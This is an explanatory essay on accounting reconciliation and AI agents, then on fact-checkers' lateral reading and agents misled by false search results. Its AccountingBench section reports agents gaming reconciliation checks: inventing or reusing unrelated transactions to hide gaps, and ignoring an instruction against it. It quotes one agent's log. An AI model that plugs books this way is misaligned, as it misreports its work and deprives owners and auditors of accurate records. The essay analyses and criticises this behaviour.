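The US Department of Defense (DoD) has to reconcile its own records with the Treasury's records of its money. According to DoD's *Accounting for Cash and Fund Balances with Treasury* (2025), staff must establish whether each transaction is correct and ready to clear, still in transit, or wrongly recorded on one side. A reconciliation is complete when they have identified and explained every difference and made someone accountable for it.

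The bank received $51,313 for March, which is $11,349 more than the $39,964 expected from the first 100 orders. The surplus is net of the 3% fee, so the agent divides it by 0.97 to get $11,700 of sales, or about 28 orders at the average of $412.

This is a strong clue, but a loan or a transfer from the owner's savings could have produced the same surplus. The agent has an explanation once it gets the next page and finds 30 orders worth exactly $11,700:

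| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| First 100 orders | $41,200 |
| 30 orders on the next page | $11,700 |
| All March orders | $52,900 |
| Less the 3% fee | −$1,587 |
| Received by the bank | $51,313 |

So far the example has assumed that the bank's figure covers exactly the March orders. If the payments company instead takes two days to pay, the March statement includes $2,813 for sales at the end of February and omits $3,298 for sales at the end of March, so its deposits total $50,828. The $485 shortfall is a timing difference, which means that both records are correct but cover slightly different sales.

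Waiting resolves a timing difference but not an error. If the agent calls the missing $3,298 a timing difference, it is predicting that the money will arrive in the first days of April, which it can then check. An error and a timing difference can also partly cancel out. With only 100 orders, the agent would find a gap of $10,864, which is the $11,349 error less the $485 timing difference. The total of the missing orders would match the gap only after the agent removed the timing difference.

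Whether to correct the books or query the other record depends on which source is the system of record, meaning the authoritative source for the fact in question. The bank is the system of record for money received. The payments company's full list is the system of record for which orders customers paid for, but the agent had seen only one page of it.

A reconciliation is worth little if one record is a copy of the other. If the shop's accounting program generated its "bank" figures from the payments tool's output, the two totals would match at $39,964. Auditors ask the bank itself to confirm a company's balance for the same reason.

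Two records can also agree because the same item is missing from both. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on realistic month-end tasks in invented companies. In one task, Muse-Spark-1.1 had to compare a law firm's list of costs advanced on behalf of clients with the matching account in the firm's main books. Both stood at zero, and the model reported that they reconciled. But the firm had booked $23,500 of contract attorney fees as an ordinary expense when it should have recorded them as a client advance. The model had retrieved the bills but hadn't opened the document that determined how to record them, and it treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting.

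Benchek and colleagues tested nine models, and the best, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the grading criteria on reconciliation tasks. No model answered more than 2.6% of all 160 tasks fully correctly in all eight attempts. The researchers had selected tasks that earlier models did badly on, so models should do better on routine work. In the low-scoring attempts they analysed from the three best models, they traced most failures to faulty reasoning about documents the model had found, and none to misusing tools.

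### Correct entries and wrong balance sheets

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on the whole bookkeeping job, from a pile of documents to a finished balance sheet. Each of the 710 records in the main test covers a month, quarter or year in an invented business and contains invoices, bank statements, contracts, tax certificates, opening balances and some irrelevant documents. People wrote the business scenarios and accounting rules, and a program combined them and calculated the correct answers. A certified accountant reviewed a smaller set of 143 records and rejected none.

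In one record, a manufacturer buys materials for £37,480.16. This is worth $49,601.24 at the exchange rate on the invoice date, but by the time the company pays, the same pounds cost $51,422.78. The model has to combine an invoice, an exchange-rate notice, a payment notice and a line on a bank statement, then write three entries, one for the purchase, one for settling the debt and one for the $1,821.54 exchange loss. Each entry must cite its supporting documents.

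The documents are consistent in 480 of the 710 records. In the other 230, the researchers planted a contradiction, such as an invoice that omits sales tax under an expired exemption certificate. For these records, the model should report the contradiction, choose its type from 23 codes and leave the balance sheet empty.

Tumpati and colleagues scored the balance sheet in two ways. They checked the one that the model reported, and they also had a program apply the model's entries to the opening balances and checked the result. These are the scores on the 480 consistent records:

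| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet correct when replayed from the entries | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

Four of the models often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet and then reported a different one. The gap was almost 41 points for DeepSeek Chat, while GPT-5 had no gap. Grok-4.3's gap was small, partly because it left out most of the entries and its incomplete books agreed with its incomplete balance sheet.

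Much of this failure is avoidable, because adding up entries doesn't require a language model. *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), makes the same point about ledger data in general, since it follows fixed rules such as equal debits and credits. An agent could write the entries and leave the balance sheet to ordinary software. That change alone would have raised DeepSeek Chat's score from 6.7% to 47.3%.

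Replaying the entries doesn't reveal whether they cite the right documents. On the smaller set of 143 records, when Gemini 3 Flash wrote an entry with the right accounts and amount, it cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. A stronger instruction about citations lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing all the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. The model seems to have had trouble telling similar documents apart, and an instruction doesn't make that easier. For an accountant checking the books, an entry with the wrong invoice attached is little better than one with no evidence.

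These scores aren't necessarily the best that current systems can do, because five of the six models ran with reasoning turned off and GPT-5 ran with it set to low. The documents were cleaner than real ones, with no handwriting, scanning errors or missing pages.

### Telling a model that its books disagree

Tumpati and colleagues then tried to repair the balance sheets. Their program replayed a model's entries, compared the result with the balance sheet the model had reported, and sent back any differences. A message might show, for example, reported current assets of $48,500 where the entries implied $51,300. It contained no correct figures and did not indicate which entry might be wrong. The model could revise its answer once.

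All three models in this experiment, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5, had a large gap between reported and replayed books. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points for each model. The feedback also worked better than giving a model several tries. On 45 records where Gemini's entries were sound but its balance sheet was wrong, one round of feedback fixed 84.4%, while choosing the best of three fresh answers fixed 28.9%.

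But the same feedback made the models worse at detecting contradictory documents. Correct detections fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Haiku. The smaller set has only 23 contradictory records, so these are net losses of three, four and twelve records. Gemini's loss was not statistically significant. After a second round of feedback, Gemini's loss grew to 21.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 40.0), while its gain in correct balance sheets grew only from 32.5 to 35.8 points.

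Tumpati and colleagues attribute the fall to the feedback misdirecting the model. A model that has overlooked a contradiction receives a list of amounts that don't match, and it tries to make them match when it should be questioning the documents. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A contradiction that the model overlooked at first would count as missed with or without feedback, so it can't lower the score. Models must also have failed to report contradictions they would otherwise have reported, either because they withdrew a warning during the revision or because the new set-up changed their first answer. The study doesn't establish which.

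The check compares two things that the same model wrote, so it can reveal an addition error but not a false invoice. Making the two agree is the right goal when the documents are sound. But if the documents contradict each other, no correct balance sheet exists, and a model that keeps adjusting the figures moves away from the right answer.

It would be safer to look for contradictions first, store the findings where the later revision can't delete them, and only then correct the totals. The feedback could also state that "these documents conflict" is an acceptable final answer. Tumpati and colleagues didn't test either change. Models were fairly good at finding contradictions when they weren't asked to balance anything. Together, the six models reported a contradiction in 80% of attempts on contradictory records and also named the right type in 72% of attempts.

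### Entries invented to make the books balance

People respond to the same pressure by posting an amount just to eliminate the difference. The DoD rules call this a forced balance entry, and bookkeepers also call it a plug. In the March case, an agent could debit the missing $11,349 to the bank account and credit it to "other income". The books would then match the bank to the cent. Even the month's profit would be right, because the missing sales of $11,700 less the missing fees of $351 come to $11,349. But sales would still be too low, and the agent would have removed the only sign that thirty orders were missing.

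A plug, an entry made only to force the balances to agree, is tempting because it takes one step, while finding the cause of the difference can take hours. If an agent may continue only when the difference is zero, a plug gets it past the check just as finding the cause would.

AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the New York research company Penrose, provides evidence that agents do this. Models kept a real software company's books for a year, closing them each month, and Penrose compared the results with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but by the end of the year balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

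The models had still kept passing the monthly reconciliation checks. In a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, readers quoted Penrose's explanation that models could pass by inventing transactions or using unrelated ones to make the numbers match. In one quoted log, an agent struggling with sign errors wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

Penrose had forbidden this in the instructions. A member of its team wrote in the thread that the prohibition reduced the behaviour at first, but that models eventually stopped following it. The team also cleared each model's context every month, so an overlong context can't be the whole cause.

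These remarks show that models invented or misused entries, but not how often. Penrose also charted only the best of three runs for each model, and the models date from mid-2025. Its comment that a human accountant would never behave this way is overstated. The DoD rules define forced entries and reject them as an adequate reconciliation, which suggests that people make them, and one participant in the thread described invented balancing entries as very common among bookkeepers.

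Using an unrelated transaction is subtler than inventing one, because the transaction is real. It is also easy. Thirty transactions that average $400 can be combined in over a billion ways, but their totals all lie between zero and $12,000, a range with only 1.2 million different amounts in cents. On average, about 900 combinations produce any given amount. An agent that searches for transactions adding up to the gap will usually find some, but the match doesn't explain the gap unless the dates, customers and references fit too.

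False entries also damage later months, since each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. According to another member of the Penrose team, models sometimes began a month with a bank balance that differed from the bank's statement by more than $100,000. They then tended to do nothing, or to record the new transactions without removing duplicates, which made the following month even harder.

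### How accountants keep a difference visible

Accountants often have to finish the month before they know what caused a difference. They can put the amount in a suspense account, which temporarily holds items whose proper place is still unknown. In an example from ACCA, a business pays $32 in cash for repairs, but the receipt is for $23. The bookkeeper debits repairs with $23, debits suspense with $9 and credits cash with $32. The books balance, and the $9 stays visible in the suspense account until someone finds out whether the receipt has swapped digits or leaves out sales tax.

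The shop's agent could do the same with the unexplained bank money. It would debit the bank account $11,349 and credit suspense the same amount. After finding the thirty orders, it would debit suspense $11,349, debit fees $351 and credit sales $11,700, which returns the suspense balance to zero.

A suspense account gives no protection if nobody investigates it. The DoD rules note that forced entries typically end up in suspense accounts, so an honest entry differs from a plug in the work that follows. Staff must research differences down to individual vouchers, clear them within 60 business days and address the underlying cause. Adding the shop's thirty orders corrects March, but every later month with more than 100 orders will be wrong until the agent starts requesting the next page. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Treasury Financial Manual Guidance* advises recording the cause of each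 difference and checking every month whether the same causes recur.

Accountants also have to examine a suspense account item by item. ACCA's guide describes an inexperienced owner whose suspense account has a balance of $1,010, the net result of four mistakes of $1,160, $120, $100 and $70 that partly cancel out. A single transaction of $1,010 would have cleared the account without correcting any of the mistakes.

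Experience can help or harm the investigation. Smith (2023), writing in *From the Editor's Desk*, a newsletter from a university finance office, advises knowing the history of the transactions but not letting preconceptions cloud one's understanding of them. An accountant who has seen fifty harmless timing differences may assume that the next one is harmless too.

Separation of duties, under which the person who records transactions shouldn't be the only one who reconciles them, guards against both carelessness and fraud. The Kansas Banker (2015) warns that employees who steal from a bank most often hide the theft in suspense accounts and in the bank's accounts with other banks. It recommends that a second employee completely redo the reconciliation every month. At one bank it describes, the second employee only looked over the first one's spreadsheet, a much weaker check because the spreadsheet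 itself may be false.

In AccountingBench, the same model recorded the transactions, investigated the differences and made the entries that cleared them. An agent that keeps books could be blocked from posting to suspense or "other income" without a person's approval. It should also be unable to change the bank data or the program that compares the totals. These limits would prevent the plug in the March example even if the agent ignored its instructions, but the agent could still cite an unrelated transaction.

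### A log of actions and their expected effects

Reconciliation needs two records, and an agent that acts through tools often has only the tool's reply. It can create another by logging each action together with the effect it expects, before it acts. It then reads the actual state from the system of record. Suppose the shop's agent has to make three refunds. The second request times out, so the agent sends it again:

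| Refund | Expected payment to the customer | Payment in the payments company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1042 | $80 | $80 |
| Order 1077 | $45 | $90 |
| Order 1103 | $45 | $0 |
| Total | $170 | $170 |

The totals agree, but one customer received the money twice and another received nothing. The agent can find compensating errors like these only by comparing the refunds one by one. The second refund went through on both attempts. The third may have failed silently or may still be in transit, so the agent should check again after the company's normal payment time before resending it.

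The software that carries out the tool calls should keep the log of what the agent requested. If the agent wrote the log from memory at the end of the task, it could leave out the repeated request, and the log would agree with its mistaken account. The expected effects have to come from the agent or its instructions, but the software can store them before the call and prevent later changes to them.

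The comparison should use a fresh query to the payments company's records. The success message returned with the refund isn't a second record, since it comes from the same call that may have failed. When actions are hard to reverse, the agent should check the first one before sending the rest. Citibank discovered through a reconciliation in 2020 that it had paid out almost $900 million by mistake, but the money had already gone.

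The agent also needs a limit below which it can ignore a difference, and it should derive that limit from a known cause. If the payments company rounds each order's fee to the nearest cent, 130 orders can produce a difference of at most 65 cents. A limit of "about 1%" would be more than $500 for the same month, enough to hide a missing order of average size.

When a difference remains after the planned checks, the agent should report both figures, the size of the gap and what it has ruled out. If the request for the next page had failed, it could tell the owner: "The payments tool lists $41,200 of March sales, but the bank deposits imply about $52,900. The tool may have left out some orders. I couldn't retrieve the rest, and I haven't changed the books to hide the difference."

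## How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar source

Reconciliation needs a second record of the same events, such as the shop's bank statement. Someone who finds a claim on an unfamiliar website usually has no such record. Professional fact-checkers face this problem every day. Before reading a page closely, they find out who is behind it and what others say about that person or organization.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared ten fact-checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations with ten academic historians and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. They chose historians because historians also evaluate sources for a living. Participants judged live websites on a laptop and could search the internet freely. They thought aloud while the researchers recorded the screen.

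### Two paediatricians' websites, a lobbying site and a lawsuit

In the first task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare two articles about bullying. One was on the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members. The other was on the website of the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools not to treat any group of pupils as particularly at risk of bullying.

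One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for the organisation's name and read about the split on Wikipedia. When he returned to the article, he recognised that its advice was partly about gay pupils. He finished in under two minutes. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while half of the historians wouldn't clearly choose between the two and 60% of the students preferred the College.

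The second task used minimumwage.com, a site arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs. Its "About" page names the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both, but neither website mentions the firm. All ten fact-checkers found the connection, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six historians found it in about six minutes, and 40% of the students found it in about seven.

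In the third task, participants read a news report about nine school students who had sued California over job protection for teachers. They then had five minutes to find out who had paid the students' legal bill of more than a million dollars. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded a campaign group called Students Matter. The Stanford students found his name fastest, but often on partisan websites and without checking it elsewhere. These are the mean results:

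| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion about the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Conclusion about the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Conclusion about minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Answer about the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Time to find who paid for the lawsuit | 128 s | 121 s | 102 s |

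Wineburg and McGrew identified two habits behind the fact-checkers' results. The first is lateral reading, in which a person leaves an unfamiliar page after a quick look and opens new browser tabs to read about it elsewhere. In vertical reading, the opposite, a person stays on the page and judges it by its appearance and contents. The second habit is click restraint, which means studying the search results before opening any. In the lawsuit task, one fact-checker spent nearly 20 seconds reading the titles, addresses and short extracts. She skipped the first three results, all from Students Matter, and opened several news reports and Wikipedia. She found Welch's name 16 seconds later than one of the students, but she had confirmed it in the *Washington Post*.

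The groups were small, and two of the ten historians worked much like fact-checkers. The websites varied in how openly they showed their agendas, but the second and third tasks favored people who investigate sponsors. The top score for minimumwage.com required participants to name the public relations firm, so it didn't measure whether they had judged the argument about wages correctly. Lateral reading gives a reader good reasons to trust or distrust a source, but a lobbying group can publish accurate figures, so an individual claim may still need its own check.

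### Why the historians trusted the wrong site

The College's article had an abstract, section headings, a medical doctor as its author and a list of references. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, and several said that citations of journals such as *Pediatrics* made them trust the article more. One of them, who never left the page, concluded that experts had reviewed the article.

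Wineburg and McGrew compare this to the representativeness heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging what something is by how closely it resembles a typical example. The College's site looked like a medical organisation's site, so the historians treated it as one. Yang and colleagues' agents made a similar mistake when they accepted invented names of the right type much more often than real values of the wrong type.

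Abstracts, citations and .org addresses are weak evidence that a website is reliable because its owner controls them. Anyone can write an abstract or cite a respected journal, and anyone can register a .org address for a fee. The owner has much less control over what newspapers, critics and former members write elsewhere.

Careful reading also can't show what a site leaves out. In Education Week (2023), Wineburg gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, which says it works to improve health. Its website doesn't reveal that the food company Mars cut ties with it over what Mars called "advocacy-led studies".

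The historians' training may even have hindered them. One spent nearly three minutes of the five-minute lawsuit task on the original court filing, because historians learn to look for primary sources, but the filing never mentions Welch. An ordinary news report would have answered the question in that time.

### Teaching the habit

The Stanford comparison doesn't show that lateral reading caused the fact-checkers' success, because they also knew more about online sources than the other groups. Trials that teach the method to only some participants are better evidence of its effect.

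Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested six 50-minute lessons in a US school district. The trial randomly assigned groups of students, rather than individuals, to the new lessons or the usual ones, a design called cluster randomisation. About 500 students in government classes at six high schools took part, according to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*.

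One lesson used two sources whose appearances misled in opposite ways. The website of the Against Malaria Foundation was plain and asked for money, but other sources showed the charity was well respected. A health tweet came from a doctor with over 280,000 followers, but US regulators had repeatedly warned his company about illegal medical claims. The teacher first judged each source by its appearance, and the students then investigated it on other websites.

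Andrews reports that students who took the lessons roughly doubled their test scores but still earned only half of the available points. Edutopia, an education website, reports gains of 71% for these students and 25% for those in ordinary classes. If both groups began at the same level, the first group finished about 37% ahead, which is a fairer measure of what the lessons added. Only some of the test's tasks required lateral reading, while others involved recognising advertising or judging a photograph from an unknown source.

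Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to assess sources, with 17,120 participants in total. On average, taught participants scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than untaught ones (g = 0.42). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average taught participant would do better than about 66% of untaught ones. A correction for possible publication bias lowered the estimate to 0.36.

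Results varied widely. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a comparable new study should fall, ran from −0.33 to 1.17, which implies that roughly one effect in seven would be negative. The 64 studies covered four teaching methods, and the 14 on lateral reading had the highest average effect (0.55). Across all four methods, the effect was larger on how people searched (0.51) than on their judgments of credibility (0.29), so people seem to learn to look elsewhere more easily than they learn to judge what they find.

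In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) showed some participants a pop-up about lateral reading and click restraint before they judged a social media post. In two experiments with 5,387 people, the pop-up increased the use of both techniques and improved accuracy when participants didn't know the source. Paying people for correct answers improved accuracy more generally, so some of them were probably able to check but had little reason to.

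The most recent large trial gives less reason for optimism. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports on a representative sample of 2,666 German adults. Some learned to investigate news outlets by lateral reading, and others learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both groups became slightly better at telling reliable from unreliable information, though some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between either group and the control group. People hadn't necessarily forgotten the lesson, because all the groups, including the control group, had improved by then.

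These trials suggest that lessons with practice help moderately and that brief instruction has a small, uncertain benefit. An agent doesn't need to remember a lesson for two weeks, since its developer can include the instruction in every task. But an agent could also search for information about a source and still misjudge it.

### When searching makes a false story more convincing

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news. We would expect the opposite if outside sources were more informative than the page itself. The researchers collected popular news articles soon after publication and asked six professional fact-checkers to classify them. In the first experiment, they encouraged half of the participants to search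 online before judging the articles. This raised the probability that a participant would rate a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to 36%.

The next three experiments produced increases of 18% to 22%. In one of them, participants judged the articles three to six months after publication. In the second experiment, each person judged an article before and after searching. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called it false changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

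In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record the search results that people saw. The increase in belief appeared among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison can't establish that the poor results caused the increase, because people's results depended partly on what they typed. Those with weaker digital skills, for example, were more likely to search for the article's exact headline or web address.

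The results depended heavily on the query. When people searched for the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% for other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned an unreliable source, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

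Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics or phrases on which search engines find little reliable material. Publishers of false stories often copy one another and use distinctive phrases that reputable outlets avoid. A reader who searches for such a phrase finds several websites that seem to confirm the story. The publisher thus influences what the reader finds elsewhere, which removes much of the advantage of leaving the page.

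These experiments are strong evidence against simply telling people to search more, but much weaker evidence against trained lateral reading. The participants received brief instructions to search, while a fact-checker would typically look up the publisher and choose carefully among the results. But Aslett and colleagues had no group trained in lateral reading, so they didn't show that training would have prevented the effect. Even queries that avoided the headline returned an unreliable site about a fifth of the time.

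Other studies suggest that searching doesn't always make matters worse. In the German trial, both kinds of instruction seemed to increase searching, and the researchers found no evidence that either backfired. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a study of 104 people, participants found misleading videos less credible after searching online. The effect probably depends on the topic, the available sources and how people search.

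### Agents and a false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents look for more evidence when a prominent article is false. They generated four small invented internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that an agent couldn't answer from memory. The agent could open any article and run searches that returned ten results at a time. In half the runs, they placed one false article at the top of the first set of results and left the true articles available.

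In one example, GPT-4o had to find the maximum fine for using an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four independent articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. A false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist and called the correct figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

A single false article reduced accuracy sharply in every model that could do the task:

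| Model | Accuracy with normal results | Accuracy with a false top result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models answered almost nothing correctly in either condition.

The agents hardly searched more with the false article than with normal results. GPT-5 made an average of 6.61 tool calls with the false article and 6.45 without it, although the limit was 100 rounds and the prompt told it to be sceptical and to compare several sources where possible. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, agents often made more tool calls when the outputs were corrupted.

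Too little searching only partly explains the errors. In some runs, GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure. It had looked elsewhere, as a lateral reader does first, but drew the wrong conclusion. Requiring agents to open more articles would not have corrected those answers.

People did far better on a small sample of the same questions (50, all from one invented internet), answering 98% correctly under normal conditions and 93% with the false article. The same person answered each question under both conditions, so remembering the first attempt may have helped with the second. Shah and Ozgur use the result mainly to show that the questions were answerable.

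The experiment also tested only part of lateral reading. The agents could find other articles about the fine, but most of the clues concerned the claim rather than the publisher's reputation. On the real internet, a model may recognise an unreliable publisher or find criticism of it. Newer models may do better than these six, although Yang and colleagues found that several still adopted about half of the wrong answers planted in search results.

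Shah and Ozgur always put the false article first. It may have been persuasive because of its position, because it was written to rebut the true answer, or for both reasons. Click restraint would help mainly with the effect of position.

### Investigating the tool before rereading its output

An agent adapting lateral reading would investigate the tool before rereading an unfamiliar output. It would find out what produced the output, what omissions are listed in the tool's documentation, and what other people or systems report about the tool.

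In the March sales example, the agent has a list of 100 orders from the payments tool. Reading vertically, it could look for duplicates and add the amounts again, and both checks would pass. If it opens the documentation instead, it learns about the page limit and the cursor and can request the missing thirty orders.

This takes little time, and the agent needs to do it only once per tool. The agent or its developer can store the limit for later tasks and recheck the documentation when the tool changes. The agent could also look up the limit before its first request, so that it can state in advance what it expects.

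Documentation is the tool provider's own account, like a website's "About" page. Fact-checkers gave little weight to an organisation's claim on such a page that it was independent. A stated page limit is more credible, because a provider has little reason to invent a restriction on its own product. But the agent shouldn't conclude that there is no limit just because the documentation doesn't mention one. Singh and colleagues found many silent failures in the programming interfaces or in the code that connects them to agents, and the documentation may not cover these failures.

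Reports from elsewhere can help an agent check a tool's output. Other developers may have described missing records in a public list of known faults, or the shop's earlier monthly reports may show totals that the tool can't reproduce. If the output came from another agent, the agent checking it could find out which documents the other one opened, then read the decisive passage in the original.

The agent should also avoid putting the doubtful answer in its query. If it searched for the invented study about fines, it would probably find the article the study came from. Searching for the law and the word "penalty" would be more likely to find independent accounts. For the March sales, searching for the payments tool's name with "missing orders" or "page limit" would be more useful than querying the tool to confirm $41,200.

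An agent has to check a tool's limits as well as its provider's reputation. The payments tool may be well known and its provider honest, but an agent that checked only whether the provider was trustworthy would accept the incomplete total.

Shah and Ozgur suggest that software could make agents follow such procedures, which is harder to do with people. For example, it could prevent an agent from using a new tool's output until the agent had recorded the tool's limits. They didn't test any enforced procedure. Recording a tool's limits should help with page limits, because the agent could compare its result with a definite number. It would help less with conflicting articles, where the agent has to decide which source to believe.

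### Choosing a query and reading the results

Some of the fact-checkers' actions are easy to write as rules. An agent can look up an unfamiliar publisher before relying on its article, search for exact names in quotation marks, and read all ten search results before opening one. It can also require a second source for an important fact.

Choosing a search query is hard. One historian investigating minimumwage.com searched for "minimum wage.com", with a space, and every result on the first page came from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?", got another page of useless results and gave up. Wineburg and McGrew suggest that quotation marks and words such as "funding" would have helped. Those techniques are useful for finding a sponsor, but they don't help an agent choose a query when it has a different kind of doubt.

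Reading a page of search results also depends on background knowledge, which the study describes but does not turn into a procedure. The fact-checkers decided which results to skip by using what they knew about the political leanings of many websites and about how organisations can push their own pages to the top of the results. Wineburg and McGrew report that the fact-checkers never consulted a list of questions before searching.

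The school lessons did include written questions. Students had to name the organisation behind a source, say what they had learned about it elsewhere and list the websites they had used. They then had to explain how they knew those websites were trustworthy, which raises the original problem again for the websites themselves. People usually stop checking when they reach a source they already know. A developer could give an agent a list of trusted sources or a written newsroom procedure.

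But a fixed list would leave out some of what the fact-checkers did. While investigating the Employment Policies Institute, one of them skipped the first four search results and opened SourceWatch, a website that described the institute as a front for a public relations firm. She treated this claim as a lead to verify, so she followed SourceWatch's citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the text for the institute's name.

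## A news agency's fact-checking rules rewritten for an agent

Fact-checkers rely partly on experience, but their employers have also written down many of their routines. Agence France-Presse (AFP), an international news agency, publishes the rules its fact-checkers follow. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) presents SkillCheck, an agent that consults a rewritten version of those rules while it works. The agent judged claims more accurately with the rewritten rules than without them. AFP's original text helped very little, so most of the gain came from the rewriting.

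### How a checking desk works through a text

Some magazines check every article before they print it. The German news weekly Der Spiegel has an unusually large department for this, the Dokumentation. Hauke Janssen, who works there, told Detel (2009), in *Besserwisser von Beruf*, that the checkers first underline every fact in a text and then check the facts one by one. They may have two weeks for an article or only an hour. Misspelt first names and wrong ages are the most common errors, but some errors are serious. Janssen also told Digiday that University of Hamburg researchers had counted 1,153 corrections by the department in a single issue.

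Suppose an article contains the sentence "The mayor, 52, told a crowd of 3,000 that the bridge was unsafe." A checker has to verify the mayor's age, the size of the crowd, the mayor's words and the state of the bridge. The last two are easy to confuse. The mayor may have said this about a safe bridge, or the bridge may be unsafe although the mayor never mentioned it.

AFP's fact-checkers mostly examine claims that are already circulating online. AFP's *How we work* gives different instructions for different kinds of material:

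| Material | What the fact-checker does |
|---|---|
| Quotation | Finds a recording or official transcript, looks at the speaker's own accounts and contacts the speaker |
| Statistic | Finds the original study, reads its method and consults its authors or other experts |
| Image | Searches for earlier copies and compares visible details with the supposed place and date |
| Central claim of the fact-check | Confirms it with at least two independent sources |

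The fact-checker saves copies of the claim and the evidence in case either disappears, and links to the evidence so readers can repeat the steps. An editor discusses what evidence the check will need and edits the article before publication.

EFCSN's *Verified Members* (2023), an assessment by a European network of fact-checking organisations, describes one such check. A false story claimed that CNN had quoted Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán accusing two Bulgarian politicians of taking a bribe to send troops to Ukraine. AFP's Bulgarian team wrote to Orbán's press office, which replied that he had not said this. A press office might deny a real but embarrassing quotation, so a denial is only one piece of evidence. The team also consulted a Bulgarian expert.

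Checkers at The New Yorker try to speak to every person in a story, according to Columbia Journalism Review. They also object when an argument leaves out something essential, even if each fact in it is correct.

### Ten reference files

Chen and colleagues looked at the guidelines of several fact-checking organisations and chose AFP's because they were the most open about procedure. They worked from *How we work* and AFP's Fact-Checking Stylebook. They used Anthropic's Skill Creator to have Claude Opus 4.7 turn the guidelines into a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent can consult during a task. They report that the conversion added no fact-checking rules to AFP's.

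SkillCheck keeps only the procedures for finding evidence and judging a claim, and leaves out editorial policies and tasks specific to human staff. The paper doesn't list every omission, but a comparison with AFP's page makes the main ones fairly clear. AFP's fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate, contact the people involved, consult colleagues and answer to an editor, none of which is mentioned in the descriptions of SkillCheck's files.

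Some of these tasks produce evidence that an agent can't find by searching. In 2024, for example, AFP investigated a video that supposedly showed French armoured vehicles in the Ukrainian city of Odesa. An election poster in the video led the fact-checkers to a town in Poland. Colleagues in Warsaw contacted local officials, and people from the election campaign supplied a photograph of the exact spot. An agent might have recognised the poster, but it couldn't have got that photograph from a search engine.

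The finished skill has a short main file and ten reference files. The reference files cover splitting a claim into checkable parts, writing search queries, rating sources, comparing sources, deciding whether there is enough evidence, finding missing context, checking numbers, checking quotations, looking for evidence against one's first impression, and reaching a verdict.

SkillCheck adds the skill to DEFAME, an existing fact-checking agent. DEFAME plans searches, reads and records the results, and eventually gives a verdict. In SkillCheck, the agent also reads the main file and a catalogue of the other ten at each step, and names the ones it needs. The software then gives the agent their full text. An agent checking a quotation could request the files on quotations and search queries, but not the one on numbers.

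### More correct verdicts at a higher cost

The main test used 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of English-language claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. The agent had to label each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or resting on conflicting or selectively chosen evidence. It searched a fixed set of documents that contained the relevant evidence along with many distractions.

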